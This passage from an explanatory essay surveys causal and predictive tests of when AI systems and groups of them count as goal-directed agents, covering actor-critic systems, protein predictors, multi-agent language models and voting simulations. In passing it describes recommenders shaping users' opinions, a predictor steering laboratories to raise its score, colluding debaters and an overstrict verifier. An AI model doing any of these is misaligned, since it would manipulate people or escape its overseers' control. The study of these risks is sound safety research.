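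Real systems rarely play exact best responses, so *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* lets the modeller choose the standard of rationality, for instance by accepting any policy close enough to the best. Maximising some utility function is not enough to distinguish agents from other things, because everything, including a rock, perfectly maximises a function that gives every outcome the same value. The paper therefore calls something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

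Language models are especially likely to switch without a reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they can react strongly to word order and commas, and that the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model's second-choice action was inserted into its written reasoning. The model's top choice switched to the inserted action in every case where it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. Editing a model's reasoning interferes with the decision itself, so this result isn't a clean violation of the assumption about ties. But telling a model about a new consequence also adds text, and the model may be responding partly to the wording.

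The test assumes that experimenters can set any mechanism, which is false in chemistry. In a critique of Kenton and colleagues on LessWrong, Roman Leventov argued that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and it can be observed only through its object-level variable. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. He thought the test was useful mainly because the experiment could be run in principle, which makes informal arguments about agency more precise. Leventov's objection is weaker for software, because an experimenter can rewrite a scoring rule or simulate a laboratory that behaves differently.

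The restriction on terminal arrows is harder to assess because the method identifies decisions only by these arrows. If a non-decision had one, the method would label it a decision and could not detect the error.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone modifies a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room gets cold, making the room colder, so by the causal definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

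They reach the same verdict on most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process adapts. After training, the policy is usually frozen, so it keeps doing what used to work.

Leventov pointed out that most people think of agents as physical objects, so they will find it strange to call "a thermostat plus its creation process" an agent. This grouping is also awkward for composite systems, because whoever deploys a trained part doesn't deploy its training. Including the creation process is still useful because it shows what a part's behaviour is good for. How the part responds when conditions change depends on its own ability to adapt. A frozen policy trained to find cheese on the right was shaped by a goal, but it will keep walking right after the cheese has moved.

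Everitt suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that can themselves adapt, rather than merely inheriting their agency from evolution, design or training. A spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so in his view it reflects a choice made by evolution. Humans, however, can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

### Is a structure predictor an agent?

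One of Kenton and colleagues' examples is very close to the case of protein-structure predictors, which they don't discuss. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives a correct or incorrect reading. A modeller who includes all three variables finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale, and so marks the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as its goal. A modeller who leaves out the blueprint finds that the thermometer would have been different, and so marks the thermometer as the decision. A modeller who instead leaves out the correctness of the readings marks the thermometer as the blueprint's goal. None of the three is mistaken, because what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the variables in the model.

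A frozen structure predictor, like the finished thermometer, isn't an agent. If a laboratory moves to conditions in which a protein folds differently and nobody changes the input, the predictor returns the same structure as before.

The predictor does adapt when its training process is included. If the proteins in the training data had folded differently, training would have produced different parameters. A terminal arrow runs from the accuracy score to the predictor, so the predictor and its training together are an agent whose goal is accuracy. That goal doesn't extend to what chemists do with the predictions, because changing that has no effect on training as long as the experimental structures used for scoring stay the same.

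The result depends on how much of the creation process the causal model includes. The developers presumably wanted a predictor useful to biologists, and might have trained a different one if biologists had needed something else. In a causal model that includes the developers, accuracy may become a means to usefulness.

We could take "tool" to mean an agent whose goal is as local as this one. That fits the definition of a tool as a part with no goal for how its output is used. We could test for this by changing only what happens downstream of the output and seeing whether the part responds. A part could then be an agent with respect to its own accuracy and a tool with respect to the drug. This seems better than requiring tools to have no goals at all, since almost any trained component would fail that standard once we counted its training.

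However, a local goal may be broader than it seems. An earlier proposal for a safer recommender system was to reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for actual clicks, which would supposedly remove its incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly fit such user models to past clicks. If so, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the predicted clicks, which changes the recommender's policy. The recommender is then influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

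Something similar could happen to a structure predictor if laboratories mostly measured proteins it was confident about and developers retrained it on those measurements. Its outputs would then affect which proteins it was later scored on. If training took account of that effect, the predictor could raise its score by steering laboratories towards easy proteins, even though its goal would still be accuracy. A local goal makes a part a tool only if the part can't serve that goal by influencing things further away.

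### Frozen language models that adapt

A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, like those of a structure predictor. But a model that learns from its prompt that a command now deletes files will often stop using that command to save files. It is unclear whether this counts as a change of policy.

The warning changes the model's policy if "policy" means how the model approaches the rest of the task, but not if it means the complete map from every possible prompt to an output, because the parameters fix that map and the warning is one more input. Ryan Carey raised the general problem in a comment on the Alignment Forum summary by Kenton and colleagues. He argued that the definition works well once someone has separated policies from ordinary variables, but that it doesn't say how to separate them in a physical system, and that there may be no objectively right way.

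Everitt answered that repetition provides a natural division. A program that repeatedly chooses among slot machines will choose differently in the second round because of what it won in the first. If we stop tracking the individual rounds, we are left with an arrow from the payout rule to the policy. Another point in Leventov's critique is a problem for this answer. Agents that can reflect may change policy after a single event, so a model that fixes policies within each round will miss some of what they do. For example, a language model may change its plan after reading one warning.

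The complete-map reading is too strict, because it would also rule out people. One could describe a newborn's brain as a fixed rule that maps a lifetime of experience to a lifetime of actions, and under that description nobody would ever count as adapting. Under the looser reading, even some very simple devices count, such as a thermostat that adapts when someone flips its switch between heating and cooling.

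A more useful question is how much a system adapts, and how fast. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, compare a person who puts on a coat with a species that grows thicker fur over many generations. They suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, how many changes in its environment it can handle, and how many goals it can take on. The switchable thermostat handles one change that its designers foresaw, while a language model can respond to many, including some that nobody had in mind during training. By Everitt's standard, the language model is therefore at least partly a proper agent, even with frozen parameters.

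Telling a model that the task has changed can mean giving it a new goal, as in "Make the protein easy to manufacture instead", or keeping the same goal but telling it that its choices will have different effects, as in "The laboratory's new cells can't produce long proteins". A response to the first message shows that someone can redirect the model. Only a response to the second is evidence that the model was choosing its actions for their effects.

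The evidence also needs a control. Suppose a worker recommends short proteins in 30 of 100 runs, in 80 after the message about the new cells, and in 33 after an equally long message about the laboratory's new furniture. The worker is probably responding to the consequences. If the furniture message had raised the figure to 75, the worker would mostly be reacting to the presence of extra text.

The software around a model, often called a harness, can also make the model appear to pursue a goal by running it repeatedly until its work passes some check. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) suggests removing the harness. If the persistence stops, or the model's objectives change substantially, the objective came from outside the model. Persistence without the harness does not by itself show that the model has an objective, because a model without one would also keep producing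 text until it reached a stopping signal.

### Running the test on Systems A, B and C

Each part needs an experiment of its own, in which one kind of consequence changes and the other possible influences stay fixed.

| Part | What to change | What to hold fixed | Sign of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner in System A | Which proteins bind in the laboratory | The planner's instructions and the predictor | It proposes different sequences |
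| Predictor in System A | What the planner does with the structure | The sequence it receives | It returns a different structure |
| Worker in System B | How its report affects the final protein | The wording of its subtask | It writes a different report |
| Member of System C | How its score depends on the design | The other member's policy | It accepts different designs |

System A contains one agent, the planner, if we consider the predictor only as it is when the planner uses it. The planner, whether a person or a sufficiently capable language model, adapts to news about the laboratory, and the predictor doesn't. If we include the predictor's training, the system contains two agents, with the planner aiming for a protein that binds and the predictor aiming for accurate predictions. Leaving out the training better describes a system in use, since the training is over by then.

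In System B, if the orchestrator is told about the new cells and rewrites the subtask, the worker's report can change even if the worker is only following instructions. The experiment therefore needs an intervention that the worker can see and the orchestrator can't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) deals with interventions that are visible to only some agents. The experimenter tells only the worker about the cells and leaves its written subtask (say, "suggest ten variants of this sequence that are less likely to clump together") unchanged. If the worker still returns the same variants, it shows no sign of having the final protein as a goal.

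A worker that starts avoiding long variants may be aiming at a good final protein, or only at a sensible report. To distinguish these, the experimenter can also tell the worker that the orchestrator has already chosen a design and will file the report unread. A worker that was adapting for the sake of the protein then has no reason to adapt. If it keeps tailoring its suggestions to the new cells, its goal, if it has one, is probably only to write a sensible report.

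So System B may contain one agent with tools, or one agent and several others with local goals. The procedure can't identify a third possibility, a team of agents that happen to have the same goal. If the orchestrator and all the workers adapt for the sake of the final protein, the algorithm puts them in one cluster and counts one agent, even if they are such a team.

In System C, the binding agent preferred design P and the manufacturing agent preferred design Q. To test the binding agent, the experimenter replaces the manufacturing agent with a script that accepts either design, then raises Q's binding score to 0.95, just above P's 0.9. An agent that pursues its binding score should switch to Q. To test the manufacturing agent, the experimenter replaces the binding agent with the script and raises P's manufacturing score above Q's. If both agents switch, and neither responds to the other's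 score while the script is in place, the terminal arrows form two separate clusters and System C contains two agents.

Their memories complicate this. The binding agent might accept Q today so that the manufacturing agent gives way on the next project. Its policy would then affect its score through the manufacturing agent's reaction. An experiment that scripts the manufacturing agent's behavior removes that reason for accepting Q. To detect it, the experimenter would have to let both agents adapt over many projects, which would make it harder to tell whose goal was behind any one concession.

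The count also depends heavily on how the designers score the members. If they gave each member the sum of the two scores, the test would count the same two programs as a single agent, even though their memories would still be separate. Including fewer variables can also change the count, as it does for actor-critic systems, in which one part chooses actions and another evaluates them. Kenton expects that leaving out detail will not affect whether the test finds any agents at all.

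## When several agents can be modelled as one

Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents in an actor-critic system, which engineers usually treat as a single learner. Kenton and colleagues think that both descriptions are accurate and that the single-learner description is less detailed, but they don't explain what makes it accurate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond propose in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that a group is a collective agent if a simpler causal model, with one rational agent in place of the group, correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the detailed system.

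The criterion concerns only behaviour. Many philosophical accounts of group agency require the members to share intentions or model one another, but a school of fish avoiding a predator could meet this criterion even if the fish do neither. A market could also meet it, even though buyers and sellers want opposite things.

Predicting the effects of interventions is harder than describing what a group has done so far. Suppose a company has always bought from its cheapest supplier, who is also the owner's cousin. "The company minimises its costs" and "the company favours the cousin" fit the records equally well. If the cousin's prices rise above another supplier's, only one of these descriptions will still predict which supplier the company uses.

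### What the simpler model has to get right

The modeller first chooses a *rationality relation*, which sets the standard of rationality. For each way the rest of the system might work, the relation lists the policies that a rational agent with a given utility function could adopt. Under best response, these are only the policies with the highest expected utility. Another relation might list the policy that a particular learning algorithm would reach. Something is an agent, relative to a rationality relation and a utility function, if its policy is always on the list. As before, a non-trivial agent must also vary its behaviour.

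The modeller then has to connect the two levels of description. For a firm with a hundred employees, the detailed model has variables for what each employee does, and the simple model has one variable for what the firm produces. A *value mapping*, written $\tau$, converts detailed values into simple ones, for example by adding up everyone's output. An *intervention mapping*, written $\omega$, converts changes to the detailed model into changes to the simple one. It might translate "every salesperson now gets a bonus per sale" into "the firm now gives sales more weight in its objective".

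The simple model is a valid abstraction if

$$P_{S(\tilde M;\,\tilde y)}\big(\tau(V)\big) = P_{S(\tilde M^*;\,\omega(\tilde y))}\big(V^*\big)$$

for every intervention $\tilde y$ that $\omega$ can translate. Here $V$ stands for the detailed variables and $V^*$ for the simple ones, and $\tilde M$ and $\tilde M^*$ are the two sets of mechanisms. $S$ is the set of solutions, meaning the combinations of policies in which everyone's policy fits everyone else's, like the equilibria of a game.

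The left side gives the probabilities we get by changing the detailed system, letting all its members adjust and then summarising the result. The right side gives the probabilities we get by translating the change first and letting the single agent respond to it. The two must be equal, including when we change nothing. If the detailed system can settle in several ways, the simple model must allow the same ones. The abstraction is *strong* if every possible change to the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed system.

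Showing that a group of agents has a goal takes much more than calling the group one agent. In the formal model of *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), agents can send one another numbers, and any collection of them, viewed as a whole, is "just a *bigger* agent". This is useful for extending results about one program to several, but because it applies to every collection, it doesn't help identify which collections have a goal.

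### The actor and the critic

In an actor-critic system, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor chooses an action on the basis of those predictions. Kenton and colleagues analyse a version with a single decision. The action $a$ affects a state, and the state affects the reward $r$. The critic gives each action a score $Q(a)$. The actor's utility is the score of the action it picks, and the critic's utility is

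$$-(r - Q(a))^2$$

which is highest on average when the score equals the expected reward. So the actor wants a high score and the critic wants an accurate one. Neither has reward as its goal.

Suppose there are two actions and two states, each labelled 0 and 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 does so with probability 0.7. The chance of a reward is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. An accurate critic will give the scores

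$$Q(0) = 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$$
$$Q(1) = 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.66$$

and the actor will choose action 1. If we swap the reward probabilities, so that state 0 is now the good one, the scores become 0.74 and 0.34 once the critic has adjusted. The actor switches to action 0.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure analyses each part separately. If the critic's scores stay fixed, the actor doesn't respond to the swap, because it only follows the scores. The critic does respond, but only to keep its predictions accurate, and it does equally well whichever state occurs. The procedure therefore finds two agents with different utilities, and under the usual way of reading incentives from a causal graph, neither has an incentive to influence the state. Yet the pair does influence it, since the actor takes the action that makes state 1 more likely before the swap and the one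 that makes state 0 more likely afterwards.

Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a similar problem in 2019. It seems reasonable to draw the same system with the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the critic's surroundings. In that graph, neither the state nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's decision to its utility, so under the standard analysis the system isn't trying to influence either. Christiano therefore questioned whether such analyses were reliable. Kenton and colleagues answer that the graph is wrong, because the actor adapts to the critic and is therefore also an agent. But the standard analysis only works for one agent and their corrected graph has two, so they conclude that analysing it would require a new concept of incentives that captures the agents' joint influence.

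*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* instead removes the critic from the model. The simple model keeps the action, the state and the reward, and its one agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Action 0 has an expected reward of 0.26 and action 1 has 0.66, so the agent picks action 1. After the swap, the values are 0.74 and 0.34, and the agent picks action 0, as the pair does. The paper proves that the match holds for all state and reward probabilities, and that the abstraction is strong. In the simple model, the state lies between the agent's action and its goal, so the standard analysis now finds that the pair, modelled as one agent, has an incentive to influence the state.

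But the one-agent model covers only some interventions. It has no critic, so it can't represent tampering with the critic's scores. If someone adds 0.5 to the score for action 0, the scores will be 0.76 for action 0 and 0.66 for the alternative. The actor will then choose action 0, even though that action's expected reward is still 0.26. We need the detailed model to predict this choice.

The proof also assumes that the critic always makes the best possible predictions. Small errors are harmless in this example, because each score can be off by almost 0.2 without changing which is higher. A critic that has stopped learning is a bigger problem. If the swap comes after training ends, the scores stay at 0.26 and 0.66, and the pair keeps choosing action 1 even though action 0 would be more than twice as good.

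Developers train both the critic and a protein-structure predictor only for accuracy, so the two have the same kind of local goal. The previous section treated such a goal as a reason to call the predictor a tool. But a part can be a tool in that sense and still help make the whole system goal-directed. The actor-critic system, for example, has a goal that neither the actor nor the critic has.

Identifying the parts from the behaviour of the whole is harder. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that an agent's beliefs can be split into any number of distinct subagents. The proof combines beliefs by logarithmic pooling, which raises each subagent's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, an agent that gives a protein design a 50% chance of working is equivalent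 to an equal-weight pool of two subagents that give it 80% and 20%, or 90% and 10%. To learn which parts a system has, we have to examine or intervene on the parts themselves.

### Two agents with the same goal

Agents with identical goals do not always amount to one agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* gives a simple example in which two agents share a utility function and each choose 0 or 1. Their utility is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if they choose differently.

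If one agent chooses 0, the other's best response is also 0, because choosing 1 would give it no reward. Both choosing 0 is therefore an equilibrium, even though both agents would prefer the equilibrium where they both choose 1. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both. The detailed model has two solutions and the simple model has one, so the simple model is not a valid abstraction.

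System C would have the same problem if its designers scored both members on the sum of binding and ease of manufacture. Both would get 1.4 for backing design Q together, 1.1 for backing design P together, and nothing if they disagreed, since the system can only submit a design that both accept. If each expected the other to insist on P, they would submit P. The causal procedure from the previous section would still count them as one agent, an error that Kenton and colleagues hope to correct.

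The pair can again be modelled as one agent under a different notion of rationality. Under *first-mover rationality*, each agent chooses as if it were going first and the others would then respond as well as they could. Here the other agent would match its choice, giving a payoff of 1 if both choose 0 and 2 if both choose 1. Both agents therefore choose 1, as the one-agent model predicts.

Modelling several agents as one only works if each agent has accurate beliefs about which other parts are agents and what they want. An agent that mistakes its partner for a fixed program that always outputs 0 will choose 0 itself. The paper suggests that which notion of rationality is used may matter particularly for AI agents, because they can interact with copies of themselves or read one another's parameters. An agent that knows the others run on the same language model has good reason to expect them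 to reason as it does, whereas agents from different companies may not.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied a game in which a shared goal is also not enough. Each agent names a whole number, and the group succeeds if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know the size of the group, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, they will keep overshooting. For example, ten agents with a target of 60 might each guess 10, learn that the total is too high, then each guess 4 and learn that it is too low.

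Riedl ran the game with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents under three sets of instructions: the rules alone, the rules plus an invented persona for each agent, and personas plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The agents' contributions complemented one another in a stable, goal-directed way only under the third set. The added instruction directs the agents' attention to how others will act, though it doesn't implement first-mover rationality.

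One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses do. With $E_t$ for the group's error in round $t$, $x_{k,t}$ for agent $k$'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and $I$ for mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), the measure is

$$I(E_t; E_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(x_{k,t}; E_{t+1})$$

A positive value means that the whole carries predictive information beyond what the parts carry one by one. This is evidence that the group is integrated, but it might still not be pursuing a goal. A test of collective agency would also involve changing what counts as success and checking whether the group's behaviour adapts.

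The opinion a group of language models converges on can also depend on how many agents initially hold it. In the experiments of *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), every agent in a group ran on the same model and supported one of two opinions. On one question, groups that started evenly split consistently converged on the same opinion, but groups that started with a large enough majority for the other opinion converged on that one. The effect didn't appear for every model and every pair of opinions. Where it does appear, an observer who assigns the group one fixed preference between the opinions will predict some outcomes wrongly.

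### Countries that vote on pollution

The examples so far have exact answers. For larger groups, it is more useful to measure how well the one-agent description predicts the group's behaviour. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* does this in a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, presumably because it comes with production, but total world pollution harms them. Each country's citizens vote on its pollution level, taking into account what the other countries do.

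The simulation compares three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their preferences and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Payments between citizens make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy. Under median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under random dictator, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

The interventions make citizens value pollution less, as a tax or a campaign might. The simple model replaces each country's citizens with one agent, whose best response is

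$$q_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_c - \delta_c Q_W$$

where $q_c$ is the country's pollution and $Q_W$ is the world total. The number $\alpha_c$ represents how much the country values its own pollution, and $\delta_c$ represents how strongly it cuts back as the world total rises. A neural network learns the intervention mapping, which turns changes in the citizens' preferences into five values of $\alpha_c$. It trains on 1,000 interventions, and the table gives its average error on 500 others, added up over the five countries. The baseline always predicts that the intervention will have no effect.

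| Voting mechanism | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | down 95.0% |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | down 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | up 9.3% |

The simple model is provably exact for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, because adding up the citizens' utility functions gives a function of the same form. The remaining 5% of the error must therefore come from the network's imperfect learning. There is no such proof for median voting, so the low error there is more informative, and it shows that a country that follows its median voter behaves very much like a single agent.

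The simulation is weaker evidence of agency than these figures suggest, because the paper puts almost no restrictions on the intervention mapping. The simple model can produce any set of five pollution levels exactly if we set $\alpha_c = 2(q_c + \delta_c Q_W)$. So in principle, any voting rule without randomness could pass, as long as the mapping can assign each country a new goal after every intervention. A stricter test would let a country's $\alpha_c$ depend only on the preferences of its own citizens. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves would still pass, and it would be interesting to know how well median voting would do.

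Under random dictator, the citizens' preferences can't be used to predict which citizen will be drawn, so no mapping from preferences to goals can predict the outcome well. But once the draw is known, the country acts exactly like an agent with that citizen's utility function. The country fails the test because its goal changes from one draw to the next, and the simple model assumes that the goal stays the same unless someone's preferences change.

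### Wholes made of parts that never adapt

Ruling out a collective agent would often be more useful than finding one. By Proposition 16 of *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, a system can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its parts ever changes its policy in response to how the rest of the system works. The proposition requires a strong abstraction, and the simple model must keep every distinction between the things the group observes.

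The proof starts with any two situations that the simple model allows. Because the abstraction is strong, each corresponds to some intervention on the detailed system. The parts keep the same policies in both, so they respond in the same way to whatever they observe. If the simple model preserves those observations, the whole also responds in the same way in both situations. It would then behave the same way in every situation, which would make it a trivial agent.

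The condition about observations matters because a coarse description can make a fixed rule look adaptive. Imagine a program that suggests a shorter protein whenever a laboratory reports "clumped" and a longer one whenever it reports "fine". Suppose the simple model records only that a report has arrived. If 20% of the reports are "clumped", the program will appear to suggest shorter proteins 20% of the time. If the laboratory changes its methods and the figure rises to 80%, the share of shorter proteins will rise with it, and the program will seem to have changed its policy even though it still follows the same rule.

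The proposition is fairly reassuring for a collection of frozen predictors, each with a fixed rule, but much less so for language models. As the previous section explained, we can call a frozen model's response to news in its prompt a change of policy, or treat the prompt as one more observation. If the response is a change of policy, the proposition doesn't apply. If the prompt is an observation, the proposition may apply, but then the conclusion that the group isn't an agent only means that it follows one very complicated fixed rule. A group following such a rule can still pursue a goal across a wide range of prompts.

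The proposition also doesn't apply if even one part adapts. This doesn't imply that the whole is an agent, since the part may be adapting for reasons unrelated to any goal of the group. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* presents the proposition as a first example of a result about when agency can't emerge, and suggests a more complete theory as further work.

### Groups of language models

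The paper contains no experiments with language models, but an appendix discusses how the framework could apply to them. One suggested application is debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate is only useful if the participants are opponents. If they collude, they may form a collective agent with a goal other than honest argument, and a result like Proposition 16 might help rule this out. The framework could also help detect goals that emerge when language models interact through messages, a shared memory or a shared environment.

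The appendix acknowledges that the framework describes where agents settle but not how they get there. Agents that learn at the same time can cycle through strategies in response to each other without ever settling, and a model built on equilibria doesn't capture that. For systems too large to model in detail, the appendix suggests treating each complete policy as a single move in a smaller game and gradually adding policies to that game.

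*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* appeared in the proceedings of a causal learning conference in April 2026. No published work seems to have applied it to language-model agents yet, but other research has produced good candidates for such a test.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained groups of language-model agents on a collective reward. A "CEO" agent can hire up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. All the agents use the same parameters, and training gives every word they write the same credit for the group's result. Zarov and colleagues contrast this with Kimi K2.5, whose developers froze the subagents and trained only the orchestrator, partly because it is hard to tell which agent deserves the credit.

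The groups became more organised as training went on. The share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and in tasks that involved building software, the share of hires with a leading role rose from about 1% to 11%. These changes are consistent both with the group adapting as a whole and with training having settled on a decent way of working when a better one was available, as with the two agents who both choose 0. To tell these apart, one could change what the groups earn reward for, let them adapt, and compare their new plans with the plans that would earn the most.

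The groups' benchmark results don't show whether a group can be modelled as one agent either. With eight specialists, the score on a test of advanced mathematical proofs rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. Across all the benchmarks, a single agent allowed to write as much text as the group recovered about four fifths of the group's gain. So a group and a single agent can be similarly capable, but the abstraction criterion concerns whether they would make the same choices when circumstances change.

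A group can also behave worse than its members without having a goal of its own. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports the pattern in its title for groups of language models that pursue a business goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) finds that the good behaviour of individual agents doesn't reliably carry over to teams, and explains this by how the work is divided. Each agent stays within its own role, so no agent pursues the safety goals that belong to the system as a whole. Telling agents about those goals and giving them the authority to pursue them seems to help. Intervening on the group can distinguish this problem from a collective agent with bad goals. If someone blocked one harmful route, a collective agent would look for another, while a team with a gap between its roles would stop causing the harm once someone closed the gap.

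### How the three systems fare

The planner and predictor of System A are much like the actor and the critic, so we can leave the predictor out of the model and describe the system as one agent that looks for a protein that binds. That description correctly predicts that the system will look for a different protein if the target changes. It may fail if the laboratory changes how proteins fold, because a frozen predictor will still return the old shapes and the planner may use them. System A is therefore one agent for a large class of interventions, but not for changes that make the predictor wrong. Unlike the actor, the planner already has the whole system's goal, so combining it with the predictor doesn't create a new goal.

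System B is one agent if its workers' reports help achieve the orchestrator's goal under all the changes we care about. The workers don't need to share that goal, just as the critic doesn't need to have reward as its goal. The description fails when a worker's own task starts to take priority over the orchestrator's goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this goal drift and gives the example of a verifier that accepts only answers that are beyond doubt, and so rejects results that already satisfy the overall task.

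Suppose the orchestrator has a design with a 70% chance of binding, and a laboratory test is cheap enough to be clearly worthwhile. A single agent with the orchestrator's goal would order the test. But if the verifier has a veto and requires a 95% chance, the system will send the design back for more work. If the test became even cheaper, a single agent should accept a lower chance of binding, but this verifier would still require 95%. An observer could try to keep the one-agent description by assuming that the system strongly dislikes failed tests, but that would only work if the system also avoided failed tests in other ways. Otherwise, the system is better described as at least two parts with different goals, or as one agent held back by a badly designed filter.

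Whether System C can be modelled as one agent depends on how its two members reach agreement. If they reliably find the design with the highest total score, they choose Q, which leads P by 1.4 to 1.1. A one-agent model with the total as its utility predicts that they will switch to P if P's manufacturing score rises from 0.2 to 0.6, because P's total is then 1.5. It also predicts that they will stay with Q if Q's manufacturing score falls from 0.8 to 0.6, because Q still leads by 1.2 to 1.1. If predictions like these keep coming true, the pair is a collective agent, even though each member cares about only one of the two scores. System C then contains two agents in the detailed model and one in the simple model.

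In the version where the last agent to propose a design decides, the pair resembles a country under a random dictator. The pair chooses P when the binding agent proposes last and Q when the manufacturing agent does, and no fixed utility function over designs predicts both choices. An observer who knows the order of proposals can predict every choice, but only by considering each agent's goals separately.

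## Measuring goal-directedness in parts and wholes

Modelling the two members of System C as one agent is worthwhile only if it helps an observer predict what the pair will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the same standard to every agent, including people. He distinguished several ways to predict a system's behaviour. An observer who takes the *physical stance* predicts it from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the *design stance* expects the system to do what its designer meant it to do, as most people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring. An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, attributes beliefs and desires to it, and predicts that it will act on them. In Dennett's view, we are justified in calling something an agent to the extent that the intentional stance predicts its behaviour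 well.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is colder than the setting" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer. AlphaGo, which plays the board game go, contains a network that can pick strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is mostly a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

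A frozen network of this kind would fail the adaptation test, since it would keep playing the same moves if the rules for winning changed. The intentional stance still applies, because it only concerns how well describing the network as having a goal predicts its behavior. An observer can also apply the stance at any scale, to a worker, an orchestrator or both together, and see where it predicts best. That comparison requires a measure of predictive success, and there are two main proposals for one.

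### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues set up a contest between two kinds of description. A *device* description is a rule that links inputs to outputs. An *agent* description is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for that goal. The observer starts by giving the two kinds equal probability and then updates by Bayes' rule. Let $M_g$ be the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, gave to the behaviour that the observer saw, and let $M_d$ be the same for the device descriptions. Then

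$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Both $M_g$ and $M_d$ are weighted averages over many descriptions. In the most general version, each extra bit of length halves a description's weight. A description that lists every move will always fit the behaviour after the fact, but it is so long that it has very little weight.

Orseau and colleagues compared device and agent descriptions of a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device description, the triangle's next move depends on its last move and on what is in front of it, which allows more than 100 trillion rules. In the agent description, the triangle aims to reach one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The device description was much more probable when the triangle ran in circles or turned at every wall. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon,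 the agent description was favoured by odds of about 940 to 1. The agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If an agent could have only one goal, the device description fitted better. If the goal could change, with a small probability penalty for each change, the agent description fitted far better. This is relevant to groups whose goal depends on who is in charge. A country ruled by a randomly chosen dictator could count as one agent if each dictator ruled for a long time, but not if the country chose a new one for every decision.

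Comparing agent and device descriptions doesn't show whether a system contains anything like a planner. A device description can include a program that turns goals into actions, so a device description of an agent never has to be longer than that program plus the goal. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute, which would increase the penalty for describing an agent this way.

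### Bits above chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a system a score for goal-directedness instead of a probability. The score, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better than chance a utility function predicts the system's decisions.

A utility function doesn't predict anything until we say how competent the system is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that a system could have, and for each level they take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and how well it does. For a single decision $d$ in a situation $s$, these policies have the form

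$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])}$$

When $\beta$ is 0, the policy chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, it chooses the best option more reliably. The score of a system with policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^* \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log_2 \pi^*(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log_2 \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

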